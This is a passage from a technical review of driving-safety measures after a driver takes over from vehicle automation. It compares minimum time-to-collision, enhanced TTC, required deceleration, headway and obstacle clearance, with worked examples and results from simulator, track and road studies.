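| Time-integrated TTC | (0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 1.25 s² | 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 s² |

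Driver A came closer to a crash. Driver B scores worse on time-exposed TTC because B spent longer slowing down, and the two drivers score the same on time-integrated TTC. For a single takeover, minimum TTC is the most useful measure here.

The two totals make more sense than the minimum TTC over a long drive, because the drive contains many approaches and the minimum keeps only the worst one. Minderhoud and Bovy compared traffic with and without driver support systems, and found that some designs of adaptive cruise control were more critical than having no system. Dividing each total by the length of the drive makes drives of different lengths comparable, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) also includes this adjustment. Westhofen and colleagues rate both totals as more reliable than TTC alone, because summing over time evens out fluctuations, but they found no established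 threshold for either. Happee and colleagues left both out because they were studying single events.

### Takeovers without a request

So far, the window has started at the takeover request. At Level 2, drivers often take over without a request because they dislike what the car is doing. The window then has no starting point, and there is no takeover time, because both are measured from the request.

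The clips that Wang and Zhou collected run from 10 seconds before the system switched off to 10 seconds after. The researchers removed takeovers in which the driver was simply turning, changing lane or stopping at a red light, which left 6,206. This sorting is uncertain, because when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, 79.4% matched.

Among drivers who braked or steered, 65.6% began before the system switched off. The median lead was 0.08 s, in which a car at 108 km/h covers 2.4 m, so for a typical takeover it hardly matters whether the window starts at the driver's first action or when the system switches off. The order also depends partly on the car. Braking commonly switches the system off, and a driver who cancels with a button may leave no pedal or steering signal. Pressing the accelerator may only override the system for a while, so Wang and Zhou did not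 count it as a first action. They counted steering when the car detected the driver's hand on the wheel and the wheel was turning faster than 2 degrees per second. The 2-degree limit in the Munich experiments is an angle, so the two thresholds are not interchangeable.

For some takeovers, the minimum TTC depends on when the measurement window starts. Among takeovers where the gap was still closing when the automation switched off, about one in five had a TTC in the five seconds before switch-off that was at least as low as any in the five seconds after. A window starting at switch-off would miss the lowest value in most of these cases. Starting the window at the driver's first action would capture it only if it came after that action.

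A third option is to start measuring when the gap begins to close, which includes the part of the approach that the automation handled. Wang and Zhou did this in a separate analysis, counting from the point where the closing speed had reached 0.5 m/s and stayed there for a second. They dropped 666 of the 2,293 takeovers with a closing gap because the recordings did not show when the closing began.

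### What a report has to state

SAE's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) is a recommended practice meant to make driving measures comparable between papers. Cao and colleagues likewise want researchers to specify their parameters and time windows. For another team to recompute a minimum TTC from the same recordings, a report has to give:

- the object, and what the researchers did if it changed during the takeover
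- the two points between which they measured the gap, and the vehicle lengths they assumed
- the source of the speeds, the number of samples per second, and the type, width and order of any smoothing
- the events that open and close the window, with the threshold for each, including when a swerving car counts as past the obstacle
- the rule for moments when the gap is not shrinking, and any upper or lower limit on TTC
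- the number of crashes, the value they received, and every takeover left out, with the reason
- the threshold and the time between readings, if the report uses time-exposed or time-integrated TTC

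## When the driver brakes hard

A correctly computed minimum TTC can still mislead if the driver braked. TTC is calculated as if the present speed will continue, but a braking driver is changing that speed. This assumption can make a safe stop look like a near miss, and it can make a car a few metres behind another at motorway speed look safe.

### How braking changes TTC

If nobody brakes or steers, TTC falls by one second every second. Braking slows the fall by an amount that depends on the relative deceleration, the rate at which the closing speed drops. This is the driver's deceleration if the obstacle is stationary, or the driver's deceleration minus that of the vehicle ahead if it is moving. For example, a driver braking at 5 m/s² behind a car braking at 2 m/s² has a relative deceleration of 3 m/s².

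rate of change of TTC = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ closing speed²

The −1 comes from the shrinking gap, and the second term comes from the falling closing speed. If the closing speed drops by 10 percent in a second, for example, that drop alone adds roughly 10 percent to TTC. The 10 percent is the relative deceleration divided by the closing speed, and TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so multiplying them gives the second term.

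TTC rises only when the relative deceleration is greater than closing speed² ÷ gap. Steady braking at half that rate stops the car just as it reaches the obstacle, because the stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Between these two values, the driver is braking hard enough to stop in time, but TTC keeps falling.

In the earlier example, the driver starts braking 2 seconds after the takeover request, at 120 km/h, with 166 m to go and a TTC of 5.0 s. Stopping in time requires braking at 3.3 m/s², but TTC rises immediately only if the driver brakes harder than 6.7 m/s².

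| Steady braking | Change in TTC at first, per second | Outcome | Minimum TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | −0.55 s | hits the obstacle at 39 km/h | 0 s |
| 4 m/s² | −0.40 s | stops 27 m short | 3.7 s |
| 5 m/s² | −0.25 s | stops 55 m short | 4.7 s |
| 8 m/s² | +0.20 s | stops 97 m short | 5.0 s |

Braking is enough to stop at or before an obstacle if TTC falls by no more than half a second per second, a rate of −0.5 or higher. *Perceiving Collision Impacts in Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of how people perceive an approaching collision, attributes this result to Lee, who also proposed that drivers can see TTC directly. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, a paper on the visual control of movement, explains that a driver who holds the rate at exactly −0.5 brakes steadily and comes to rest right at the obstacle. In principle, drivers could use this rate to judge their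 braking without knowing their speed or distance, but it is less certain that they do. *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* (Márquez and Treviño, 2026), a review of research on how people intercept moving targets, concludes that the visual cue for TTC is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging TTC, because people combine several cues.

A falling TTC in a recording is not evidence that the driver braked too little. In the table, TTC initially falls almost equally for the first two drivers, but only one of them crashes.

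### A safe stop that looks like a near miss

Suppose a driver brakes at a constant deceleration b and stops a distance g short of a stationary obstacle. At any speed v on the way, the gap consists of g plus the braking distance still to come:

gap = g + v² ÷ 2b

Dividing by v gives TTC:

TTC = g ÷ v + v ÷ 2b

The first term grows as the car slows and the second shrinks. Multiplied together they always give g ÷ 2b, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at v = √(2bg), and the sum is then

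minimum TTC = √(2g ÷ b)

The starting speed cancels out unless the car was already slower than √(2bg) when braking began, in which case TTC rises from the start.

A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 5 m short of an obstacle has a minimum TTC of 1.41 s, reached at 25 km/h. At 8 m/s², the minimum is 1.12 s, reached at 32 km/h. Both are below the 2-second limit that Wang and Zhou used as one criterion for selecting takeovers for safety review. Yet at that moment both cars are 10 m from the obstacle and braking twice as hard as they need to. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and stops 2 m behind the last car in a queue also has a minimum of 1.41 s.

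Harder braking gives a lower minimum TTC in the formula but gave a higher one in the table above, because the table compares drivers who started braking at the same point and the formula compares drivers who stopped at the same point. To stop at the same point from 120 km/h, a driver braking at 8 m/s² must have started 74 m from the obstacle, and one braking at 5 m/s² must have started 116 m from it. The driver who braked later did leave less room for error, so the formula at least ranks the two in the right order.

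Comparing drivers at different speeds is more of a problem. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² from 50 km/h and stops 5 m short also has a minimum TTC of 1.41 s. If each driver had braked 10 percent less hard from the same point, the one coming from 50 km/h would still have stopped about 3 m short, but the one coming from 120 km/h would have hit the obstacle at 29 km/h.

Some drivers in the data that Happee and colleagues analysed came to a full stop before steering around the obstacle. Averaging minimum TTC across drivers mixes these stops with swerves at speed.

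### Matched speeds and short gaps

TTC can also fail to reflect danger. Suppose a driver has taken over and is following 4 m behind another car, both at 100 km/h. TTC is infinite because the speeds are equal. But if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver brakes just as hard 1 second later, the cars collide.

- In the first second the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 m, which leaves 1 m, and the closing speed reaches 6 m/s.
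- After that both cars slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and the last metre is gone in 0.17 s.

Before the driver's brakes come on, TTC drops from infinity to 0.17 s. The cars collide 1.17 s after the car ahead begins to brake, at a closing speed of 22 km/h.

*Control strategy for connected automated vehicles to reduce car-following risks* notes that TTC cannot reflect the risk when speeds are equal, and that many researchers use the inverse instead. But at equal speeds the inverse is zero whether the gap is 4 m or 400 m, so it doesn't reflect the risk either.

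Time headway does pick up the danger:

time headway = gap ÷ the driver's own speed

Headway is the time the car needs to reach the spot where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now. A gap of 4 m at 100 km/h is a headway of 0.14 s. Drivers are usually told to keep 2 seconds, which is 56 m at this speed. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, describes this as a buffer for emergency stops. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard to a standstill, the one behind travels further by its speed times its driver's delay in braking. It avoids a crash if its headway is at least as long as that delay.

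Vogel compared headway and TTC in 2003. According to the summary in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, a short headway is potentially dangerous even when TTC is undefined, while a low TTC means a conflict is already developing. Happee and colleagues cite Vogel for the finding that the two measures are independent when one car follows another.

TTC and headway are less independent in dangerous situations. *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data* (2014) used sensors buried in the road and found that almost all the conflicts identified by TTC also had a short headway, while many events with a risky headway were safe according to TTC. Some of this overlap follows from how the two are calculated. When the vehicle ahead is moving forwards, the closing speed is lower than the driver's own speed, so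 headway is always shorter than TTC over the same gap. When the vehicle ahead is stationary, the two are equal. For example, a TTC of 2 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s means a gap of 10 m, which at 100 km/h is a headway of 0.36 s.

Headway matters particularly after a takeover. Happee and colleagues cite work by Skottke and colleagues on automated convoys, in which cars drive close together. Drivers tended to keep following closely after they resumed manual driving. If such a driver matches the speed of the car ahead, TTC shows no danger. In the Leeds experiment by Goodridge and colleagues, the initial 25 m gap at 70 mph was a headway of 0.8 s, and drivers took about 1.2 s to brake.

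Another option is to calculate what would happen if the car ahead made an emergency stop. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes one such measure, the Potential Index for Collision with Urgent Deceleration. The vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill, and the driver behind keeps going at the same speed for a reaction time before doing the same. The measure is the distance left between the two vehicles. With a 1-second reaction time and equal braking, the 4 m gap gives −24 m, meaning a crash, and the 56 m gap gives +28 m. The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, and 1 second is optimistic for someone who has just looked up from a screen.

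### TTC in takeovers on real roads

In Wang and Zhou's road recordings, TTC usually kept falling after the driver took over. In 2,031 takeovers with usable data before and after switch-off, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. A change of vehicle ahead does not explain this, because the share was almost the same (78.4%) in the 994 cases where the car tracked the same vehicle for the full five seconds. Where drivers braked, the average TTC curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after switch-off.

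The data do not show that the drivers made things worse. When a driver takes over because the gap is closing, TTC is already falling, and it keeps falling until the braking is strong enough. The braking needed depends on the closing speed. With a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s, TTC rises as soon as the relative deceleration passes 1.25 m/s², which takes only light braking. Wang and Zhou also point out that they cannot tell how the same situations would have developed if the automation had stayed on.

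The 1.2 s is the low point of an average curve, and individual drivers may have reached their minimum earlier or later. The average also shifts whenever a driver's gap stops shrinking, because that driver then drops out of it. But the curve for the lowest 5 percent of values has a similar shape, and the very high values just before a driver drops out hardly affect that curve. The fall after switch-off is therefore probably real, but its exact timing is uncertain.

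Most of these takeovers were not close to a crash. Across all takeovers with a closing gap, the median minimum TTC fell from 12.8 s before switch-off to 8.7 s after it. In the 323 cases that the researchers labelled as rapid closing, the median after switch-off was 2.5 s, and 40% were below 2 s. These cases came from a set chosen partly for low TTC, so low values are expected.

Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 s and three-quarters within 5 s. They counted a conflict as resolved once TTC had returned to its earlier level, or the gap had stopped shrinking, for at least a second. In 772 cases the car lost track of the vehicle ahead before either happened, and the estimates would be off if these conflicts took much more or less time to resolve than the others.

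All of these cars had Level 2 systems, and drivers often took over without a request. They were supposed to be watching the road, so the figures cannot be applied to Level 3 drivers who look up from a screen when a tone sounds. At both levels, though, measurement needs to continue after the automation switches off.

### Enhanced TTC

One way to correct TTC for braking is to project the present deceleration forward along with the speed. This is enhanced TTC. If the closing speed falls at a constant rate, the distance closed in time t is closing speed × t − ½ × relative deceleration × t². Setting this equal to the gap and solving for t gives

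enhanced TTC = (closing speed − √(closing speed² − 2 × relative deceleration × gap)) ÷ relative deceleration

When there is no relative deceleration, researchers use ordinary TTC instead of enhanced TTC. For the driver at 120 km/h with 166 m to go, ordinary TTC is 5.0 s however hard the driver is braking. Enhanced TTC is 6.1 s at 2 m/s² and 7.5 s at 3 m/s². At 4 m/s² the number under the root is negative and there is no solution, because the car will stop before it reaches the obstacle. Enhanced TTC rises to twice the ordinary TTC when the deceleration is just enough to stop the car at the obstacle, and is undefined for any harder braking.

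Enhanced TTC removes most of the false alarm. Suppose the two drivers who stopped 5 m short from 120 km/h had braked at full strength at once. Enhanced TTC would become undefined at that moment, because no collision would be predicted, so its minimum would be the TTC when braking began. That is 3.5 s for the driver who braked at 5 m/s² and 2.2 s for the one who braked at 8 m/s². The later braker still scores worse, but neither stop looks like a near miss.

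Enhanced TTC also helps when speeds are matched, but only once the car ahead has started to brake, which makes the relative deceleration negative. In the example with the 4 m gap, enhanced TTC is 1.15 s at the instant the car ahead brakes, while ordinary TTC is still infinite. The "TTC = 3 s" and "TTC = 5 s" labels in the Leeds experiment are enhanced TTCs of this kind.

Happee and colleagues computed both versions for their simulator takeovers, and the minimum values were nearly identical. Drivers who had been driving manually throughout averaged 2.87 s for ordinary TTC and 2.83 s for enhanced TTC, and those who had been busy with the screen task averaged 1.94 s and 1.99 s. One recording shows why. The driver braked unevenly for about two seconds, hard enough that enhanced TTC twice had no value, then released the brake and passed the obstacle at 85 km/h. When TTC was lowest, the car was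 hardly slowing, and without deceleration the two measures are the same.

That result applies to drivers who steered around an obstacle, because Happee and colleagues left out events without an evasive manoeuvre. When a driver stays in the lane and brakes to a stop, the two minima can differ by a factor of two or more, as in the example above.

Enhanced TTC should not be relied on alone, because it depends on measured acceleration, the noisiest signal in a camera recording. It also assumes that the driver will keep braking at the present rate, but drivers in an emergency press the brake harder, ease off and press again. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite a 1990 study by van der Horst for the view that assuming constant acceleration makes the predictions less realistic. Happee and colleagues prefer ordinary TTC for comparing groups, but find enhanced TTC useful for studying a single takeover, because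 it no longer has a value once the braking is sufficient to avoid a collision.

### Required deceleration

The other correction is to ask how hard the driver has to brake. Required deceleration is the constant braking needed to avoid a collision from the present gap and closing speed:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

It is the same threshold that separated stopping from crashing earlier, now used as a measure. In the 233 m scenario at 120 km/h, a driver who did nothing would see it rise like this, ignoring the slight slowing of the car:

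| Time since the request | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 233 m | 7.0 s | 2.4 m/s² |
| 2 s | 166 m | 5.0 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 100 m | 3.0 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 66 m | 2.0 s | 8.4 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 50 m | 1.5 s | 11.2 m/s² |

The brakes in the BMW simulator could slow the car at up to about 11 m/s², so after five and a half seconds the driver could no longer stop in time and had to steer.

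Unlike TTC, required deceleration takes speed into account. It equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so a TTC of 2 s calls for 8.3 m/s² at 120 km/h but only 3.5 m/s² at 50 km/h. During braking, it falls if the driver is braking harder than necessary and rises if the driver is braking too gently. For the two drivers who braked from 120 km/h and stopped 5 m short, it was highest when they began to brake, at 4.8 and 7.5 m/s², and then dropped towards zero. TTC was lowest near the end of the stop, when the danger was nearly over.

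Wang and Zhou compared the required deceleration with the hardest braking they recorded after each takeover. Drivers generally braked harder than they needed to, and harder still when they were closing faster. The basic formula leaves out any delay before braking, so it somewhat understates the deceleration drivers needed. If a driver 100 m from the obstacle at 120 km/h needs another second before braking, the required deceleration is 8.3 m/s² instead of 5.6.

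The basic formula also treats the speed of the vehicle ahead as constant. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* includes a version that accounts for changes in that speed. In the example with the 4 m gap, the driver who begins to brake after one second has 1 m left and a closing speed of 6 m/s. The basic formula gives 18 m/s². With the car ahead still braking at 6 m/s², the driver would need 24 m/s², far more than an ordinary car's brakes can deliver. Before the car ahead braked, both versions gave zero, so required deceleration misses the danger of a short gap at equal speeds, just as TTC does. A related measure, Deceleration to Safety Time, gives the braking needed to keep a chosen time gap rather than only to avoid contact.

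Required deceleration means little unless the road's grip is known. A driver can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but on ice even 3 m/s² may be too much. Required deceleration also means little when the driver avoids the obstacle by steering. A car changing lanes at a steady 120 km/h has a required deceleration of 13.9 m/s² if it is still partly in the blocked lane 40 m from the obstacle, even though its driver may not need to brake at all.

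## When the driver steers around the obstacle

Steering, unlike braking, changes the car's path, and Hayward's definition of TTC assumes that the car continues "on the same path". During a swerve, that path could be the lane the car is in, the straight line it is pointing along, or the curve it is following at that moment. Each choice gives a different minimum TTC for the same recording, and the differences can be larger than the effects that researchers want to measure.

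### How little steering it takes to point past an obstacle

Happee and colleagues assumed a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 2 m wide and an obstacle that fills the whole lane. A car in the middle of the lane has 0.75 m of free space on each side. To pass on the left, it has to move 2.75 m sideways, which is the 0.75 m of free space plus its own 2 m width.

The car points past the obstacle much sooner than it gets there. From a given distance, it has to turn by the angle whose tangent is 2.75 m ÷ distance:

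| Distance to the obstacle | TTC at 120 km/h | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 233 m | 7.0 s | 0.7° |
| 100 m | 3.0 s | 1.6° |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 3.1° |
| 20 m | 0.6 s | 7.8° |

Once a car 100 m from the obstacle has turned 1.6 degrees, it points past the obstacle, although it has not yet moved sideways. If "the same path" in the definition of TTC means the straight line ahead, the car no longer has a TTC, but if it means the lane, the TTC is 3.0 s and still falling.

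### Heading TTC and lane-position TTC

These two readings lead to two versions of minimum TTC, each the lowest value of the gap divided by the speed. Heading TTC is measured until the car first points past the obstacle. Lane-position TTC is measured until the whole front of the car is in the new lane, which happens later, so its value is usually lower.

Suppose a driver at a steady 120 km/h starts a lane change 100 m from the obstacle. The car accelerates left at 2 m/s² for the first half of the manoeuvre and right at 2 m/s² for the second half, ending in the middle of the next lane.

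- After 0.5 s the car has moved 0.25 m and is drifting left at 1 m/s. In the 2.5 s before it reaches the obstacle, that drift would add another 2.5 m, which is just enough. The heading TTC is 2.5 s.
- After 1.8 s the car has moved 2.75 m, so its front is in the new lane. The lane-position TTC is 1.2 s.

Suppose another driver turns the car by 1.6 degrees 100 m from the obstacle and holds that direction. By the time the car reaches the obstacle, it has moved 2.75 m sideways, just enough to scrape past. Its heading TTC is 3.0 s and its lane-position TTC is zero. The scrape therefore looks safer than the proper lane change when judged by heading TTC, because that measure is taken before the car has made most of its sideways movement.

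Some researchers have extended TTC to two dimensions to predict collisions between vehicles on different headings. According to *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, a 2015 method does this from the relative movement of the two vehicles. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to sideswipes as well as rear-end collisions. This is useful when both vehicles are moving, but when the obstacle is parked, the relative movement is just the car's own, so the result is much the same as heading TTC.

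### Comparing the two on the same takeovers

Happee and colleagues computed both versions for 243 evasive manoeuvres from two earlier experiments, which used the same moving-base simulator and the same automation at 120 km/h. The 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues used time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. In the experiment Radlmayr and colleagues published in 2014, 48 drivers each met four blocked lanes about seven minutes apart, always with 7 seconds. In one of the four events, traffic on both sides left no safe gap for the first 2 to 3 seconds, so drivers had to brake before changing lane. The road was otherwise empty.

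The 2014 experiment had three groups of 16 drivers. One group drove manually while doing the 2-back memory task, one did the same task while the car drove itself, and one did the screen task while the car drove itself. Comparing the two automated groups shows whether it matters that the driver's eyes were off the road. The 2013 experiment had a manual group with no task and an automated group with the screen task. The researchers excluded events in which the driver did not swerve or passed on the hard shoulder, but kept failed attempts, including collisions.

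| Group | Events | Average lane-position TTC | Average heading TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: manual, memory task | 62 | 2.87 s | 4.46 s |
| 2014: automated, memory task | 61 | 2.37 s | 4.04 s |
| 2014: automated, screen task | 62 | 1.94 s | 3.48 s |
| 2013: manual, no task | 15 | 2.39 s | 4.03 s |
| 2013: automated, screen task | 43 | 1.73 s | 3.10 s |

Heading TTC was 1.5 s higher than lane-position TTC on average. The difference matters most when researchers count near misses. Minimum TTC was between 0 and 1 second in 21% of events (about 51) when calculated from lane position, but in only 1.7% (about four) when calculated from heading. There were also four collisions, which have a TTC of zero under both methods. If those collisions are the four events in the heading count, that count includes no near misses.

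The two versions give much more similar results for the effect of automation. Happee and colleagues fitted a regression that separated the effects of automation, task, traffic and repetition. For drivers with the screen task, automation lowered lane-position TTC by 0.89 s and heading TTC by 1.10 s (p < 0.0001 for both). For drivers with the memory task, which left their eyes free, it lowered them by only about 0.3 s and 0.4 s. Reaction times would not have revealed this difference between the tasks, because both automated groups first acted roughly 0.6 s after the manual drivers. All four collisions happened in the 2014 group with the screen task.

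Most drivers contributed several events, and events from the same person are not independent, so the p-values from the full data are probably too small. The researchers repeated the comparison on 43 events, each a driver's first, with no traffic and a 7-second budget. The effect of automation on both versions remained (p < 0.005).

The choice of version therefore matters little within a study that uses one consistently, but it matters a great deal when comparing studies, because switching versions changes the average by more than automation did. Most of the other swerve and lane-change studies that Happee and colleagues looked through reported a minimum TTC without defining which paths counted as colliding. One exception was Hegeman's 2008 work on overtaking, which started measuring when the overtaking car's rear left wheel crossed the centre line.

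Happee and colleagues recommend lane position, even though heading is closer to Hayward's wording. Lane position is easy to compute, whereas real cars often do not record heading precisely enough. Happee and colleagues also argue that a car pointing past the obstacle is less certain to clear it than one already in the next lane. Since both versions led them to the same conclusions about automation, they saw no reason to use heading. They concede that lane position may be somewhat conservative, as in the smooth lane change above, where it gives 1.2 s for a driver who was never going to hit anything.

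Their preference looks right for comparing groups. At 233 m, a turn of 0.7 degrees is enough to end the heading count, and at 120 km/h that turn moves the car sideways at only 0.4 m/s. A driver could turn that much just by taking hold of the wheel clumsily, and would then score about 7 s whatever happened afterwards.

### Why a curved path does not help

An analyst can predict a turning car's path by assuming that it will keep turning at its current rate, and then check whether the resulting arc meets the obstacle. This is the steering equivalent of enhanced TTC. It works badly in a swerve because the driver turns the wheel one way and then the other.

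In the lane change that began 100 m from the obstacle, the car at first turns left at 3.4 degrees per second. If it kept turning at that rate for the 3 seconds before it reached the obstacle, it would move 9 m sideways. On a three-lane road, that would put the middle of a car that started in the right-hand lane beyond the far edge of the road. The predicted arc clears the obstacle from the moment the driver starts to steer, so TTC becomes undefined even sooner than when the path is predicted from heading.

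The opposite error happens when the driver straightens up. Suppose the driver had begun the same lane change a second earlier, 133 m from the obstacle. In the second half of the manoeuvre, the car turns right to line up with the new lane. If it kept turning right, it would swing back into the blocked lane and hit the obstacle. The curved prediction therefore shows a collision until the driver straightens the wheel, when the obstacle is 1.4 s away. The lane-position TTC for this driver is 2.2 s. The curved prediction makes this driver look worse than the one who started later, at 100 m. For the later driver, it shows no collision during straightening, because the predicted arc passes the obstacle before it returns to the blocked lane.

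Analysts have long known about this problem. Van der Horst's 1990 thesis, *A time-based analysis of road user behaviour in normal and critical encounters*, used video of traffic to look for what separates normal encounters from critical ones. Happee and colleagues quote its finding that paths predicted from a constant turning rate "easily take very peculiar shapes and lead outside the road". Johnsson and Laureshyn cite the thesis when they reject assuming a constant turning rate as a fix. Their own method compares each car or bicycle at a junction with about 50 undisturbed ones, but it stops predicting once the evasive action begins, so it cannot cover a swerve either.

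### Bends, and drivers who steer back

On a bend, the straight line ahead of a car diverges from its lane by about distance² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend). With a radius of 1,000 m, that is 5 m at a distance of 100 m. A driver who has not touched the wheel and is heading for a lorry parked 100 m down the lane would therefore have no heading TTC until about 74 m from the lorry, with 2.2 s left.

Including the turning rate solves this for a driver who is only following the bend, and Happee and colleagues say that heading TTC would need it on curved roads. But it brings back the errors described above as soon as the driver swerves. Using lane position avoids the choice of whether to include the turning rate, if the analyst measures distance along the lane and has a good map of the lane.

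A driver may also start to swerve and then steer back, for instance after noticing a car in the next lane. The rule used by Happee and colleagues stops the heading count at the first moment the car points past the obstacle. If the driver in the first example steered back after half a second, the heading TTC would stay at 2.5 s while the car drove towards the obstacle again. The lane-position count has the same weakness, but only if the driver steers back after the front of the car has left the lane. Either count can be corrected by resuming it whenever the car is again on course for the obstacle, and stopping it for good only when the car has passed the obstacle.

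### Obstacle clearance

Obstacle clearance measures how close the car comes to the obstacle as it passes, which neither version of TTC does. It is the smallest distance between the obstacle and the area the car sweeps over, and it is negative if the two overlap. A car centered in the next lane passes 0.75 m from the edge of the blocked lane.

In the simulator data, 14% of the drivers' manoeuvres had a clearance between 0 and 0.5 m, and 4.5%, or about 11, had less than 0.25 m. At a clearance of 0.25 m, the car was half a metre from the centre of its new lane, towards the obstacle. For comparison, Happee and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the typical deviation within the lane was 0.18 m in manual driving and 0.22 m after automation. They note that nobody knows what clearance is safe in an emergency manoeuvre.

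The reported clearances are probably too small. The researchers measured them as if the obstacle were as wide as the lane, but in another calculation they assumed the two stationary vehicles were about 3 m wide. If the vehicles stood in the middle of the lane, a reported clearance of 0.25 m was about 0.5 m.

Clearance and TTC are only partly related, because a driver can enter the next lane early and then drift back towards the obstacle, or enter it at the last moment and pass with a metre of clearance. After automated driving, the correlation between clearance and lane-position TTC was 0.38, so one accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Happee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both.

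Automation had no effect on average clearance, which was between 0.95 and 0.98 m in four of the five groups. The fifth, manual drivers from 2013, averaged 1.41 m, but over only 15 events. Clearances below 0.25 m were more common after automation (p = 0.042), but the small number of events makes this weak evidence. The data suggest that drivers coming out of automation mainly swerved late, and perhaps also less precisely.

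Clearance can also show a drawback that is not visible in other steering measures. In *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), 30 drivers took over in a moving-base simulator at 100 km/h, with 5 or 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The automation either released the steering wheel at once or kept applying gentle forces to it to guide the driver. With this guidance, drivers steered more steadily but passed closer to the obstacle. Van Dintel suggests that the guidance limited how sharply they could swerve.

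Clearance is hard to judge in a simulator, however. The BMW simulator's projection dome had a radius of only about 4 m, and it gave no stereo vision and no change of perspective when drivers moved their heads. So drivers could not see well where the corners of their car were, or how far away a nearby obstacle was. Happee and colleagues warn that this may explain some of the low clearances. TTC is less affected, because drivers usually decide to swerve when the obstacle is much further away.

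### Overshoot, leaving the road and grip

In a fast lane change, the car can overshoot, meaning it goes past the middle of the new lane. With 0.75 m of free space on each side, an overshoot of more than 0.75 m puts the car over the next lane line. Van Dintel lists several earlier takeover studies in which drivers overshot and then took some time to steady the car. TTC to the obstacle cannot measure this, because it applies only while the car is heading toward the obstacle.

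In the data that Happee and colleagues analysed, the largest overshoot averaged about 0.3 m in the 2014 groups, with or without automation. Some overshoot may be deliberate, because it allows a quicker lane change. Overshoot was an uninformative measure because drivers were free to use several lanes and some moved two lanes over. The researchers suggest prescribing the target lane and speed in experiments that test how precisely drivers steer.

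In 18% of the events, the car went over the edge of the road. Happee and colleagues did not consider this unsafe because there was a hard shoulder, but on a road with a ditch it would have been. A car can also leave the road when there is nothing ahead to hit, and then there is no TTC. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests with real cars in which some automated systems could not hold the lane on sharp bends such as motorway ramps. The systems could switch off suddenly and let the car leave its lane, and a driver who takes over at that moment is in serious danger.

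Grip is missing as well. Compare two drivers at 120 km/h who both end up in the middle of the next lane:

| | Starts to steer | Sideways acceleration | Lane-position TTC | Obstacle clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2.6 s before the obstacle | 2 m/s² | 0.8 s | 0.75 m |
| Driver B | 1.85 s before the obstacle | 6 m/s² | 0.8 s | 0.75 m |

TTC and clearance are identical, but B needs three times as much grip and might slide on a wet road. The highest sideways acceleration distinguishes the two. In the simulator it averaged between 2.1 and 2.6 m/s², depending on the group. Happee and colleagues compare this with a test-track study in which drivers reached about 1.4 m/s² when they changed lane as late as they normally would, and about 2.5 m/s² when they waited as long as possible. So many of the simulator swerves were hard, but few came near the limit of the tyres on a dry road.

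### Swerves in real cars

Several teams have since tested takeovers with real cars on test tracks, where drivers can see and feel the car properly. The obstacle is soft for ethical reasons. In *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), 48 Volvo employees followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved away, revealing a stationary balloon car about 3 s ahead. Some participants had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which controls only the speed. The others believed the car had been driving itself, though a hidden driver in the back seat was in control. This second group received the takeover request 9 or 18 s before the balloon car.

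All 48 drivers steered around the balloon car in time, and none braked hard. On average, drivers with the late request began to steer 2.5 s before they would have reached the car, those with cruise control 2.8 s and those with the early request 3.2 s. Peak sideways acceleration after the late request was only about 1.2 times as high as with cruise control, whereas Gold and colleagues had found accelerations two to three times as high after automation in the simulator.

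On the track, the request came before the obstacle was visible, and all drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off by the time the obstacle appeared. In the simulator, the request and the obstacle appeared together. The comparison therefore does not show that the simulator exaggerates. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the longer time budget from that of the earlier warning.

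The same difference in timing applies to *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), in which 17 drivers steered through traffic cones at 60 to 70 km/h. The cones required precise steering but no emergency swerve. Nobody crashed. After automation, the drivers began to steer at least as early as in manual driving, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder.

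Takeovers in real cars can also go badly when drivers get less warning. In *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track* (Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues, 2021), 22 drivers each faced four critical takeovers. They reacted faster than drivers in simulator studies, but those who had been reading on a handheld device controlled the car significantly worse afterwards than those who had been doing a listening task.

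Wiggerich gave drivers no takeover request in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. Thirty-nine people drove a Tesla behind another car at 60 km/h, 20 with its Level 2 system on and 19 manually. After about half an hour, the car ahead swerved around a stationary target at the last moment. Minimum TTC averaged 1.26 s with the system and 3.79 s without it, and three drivers using the system hit the target.

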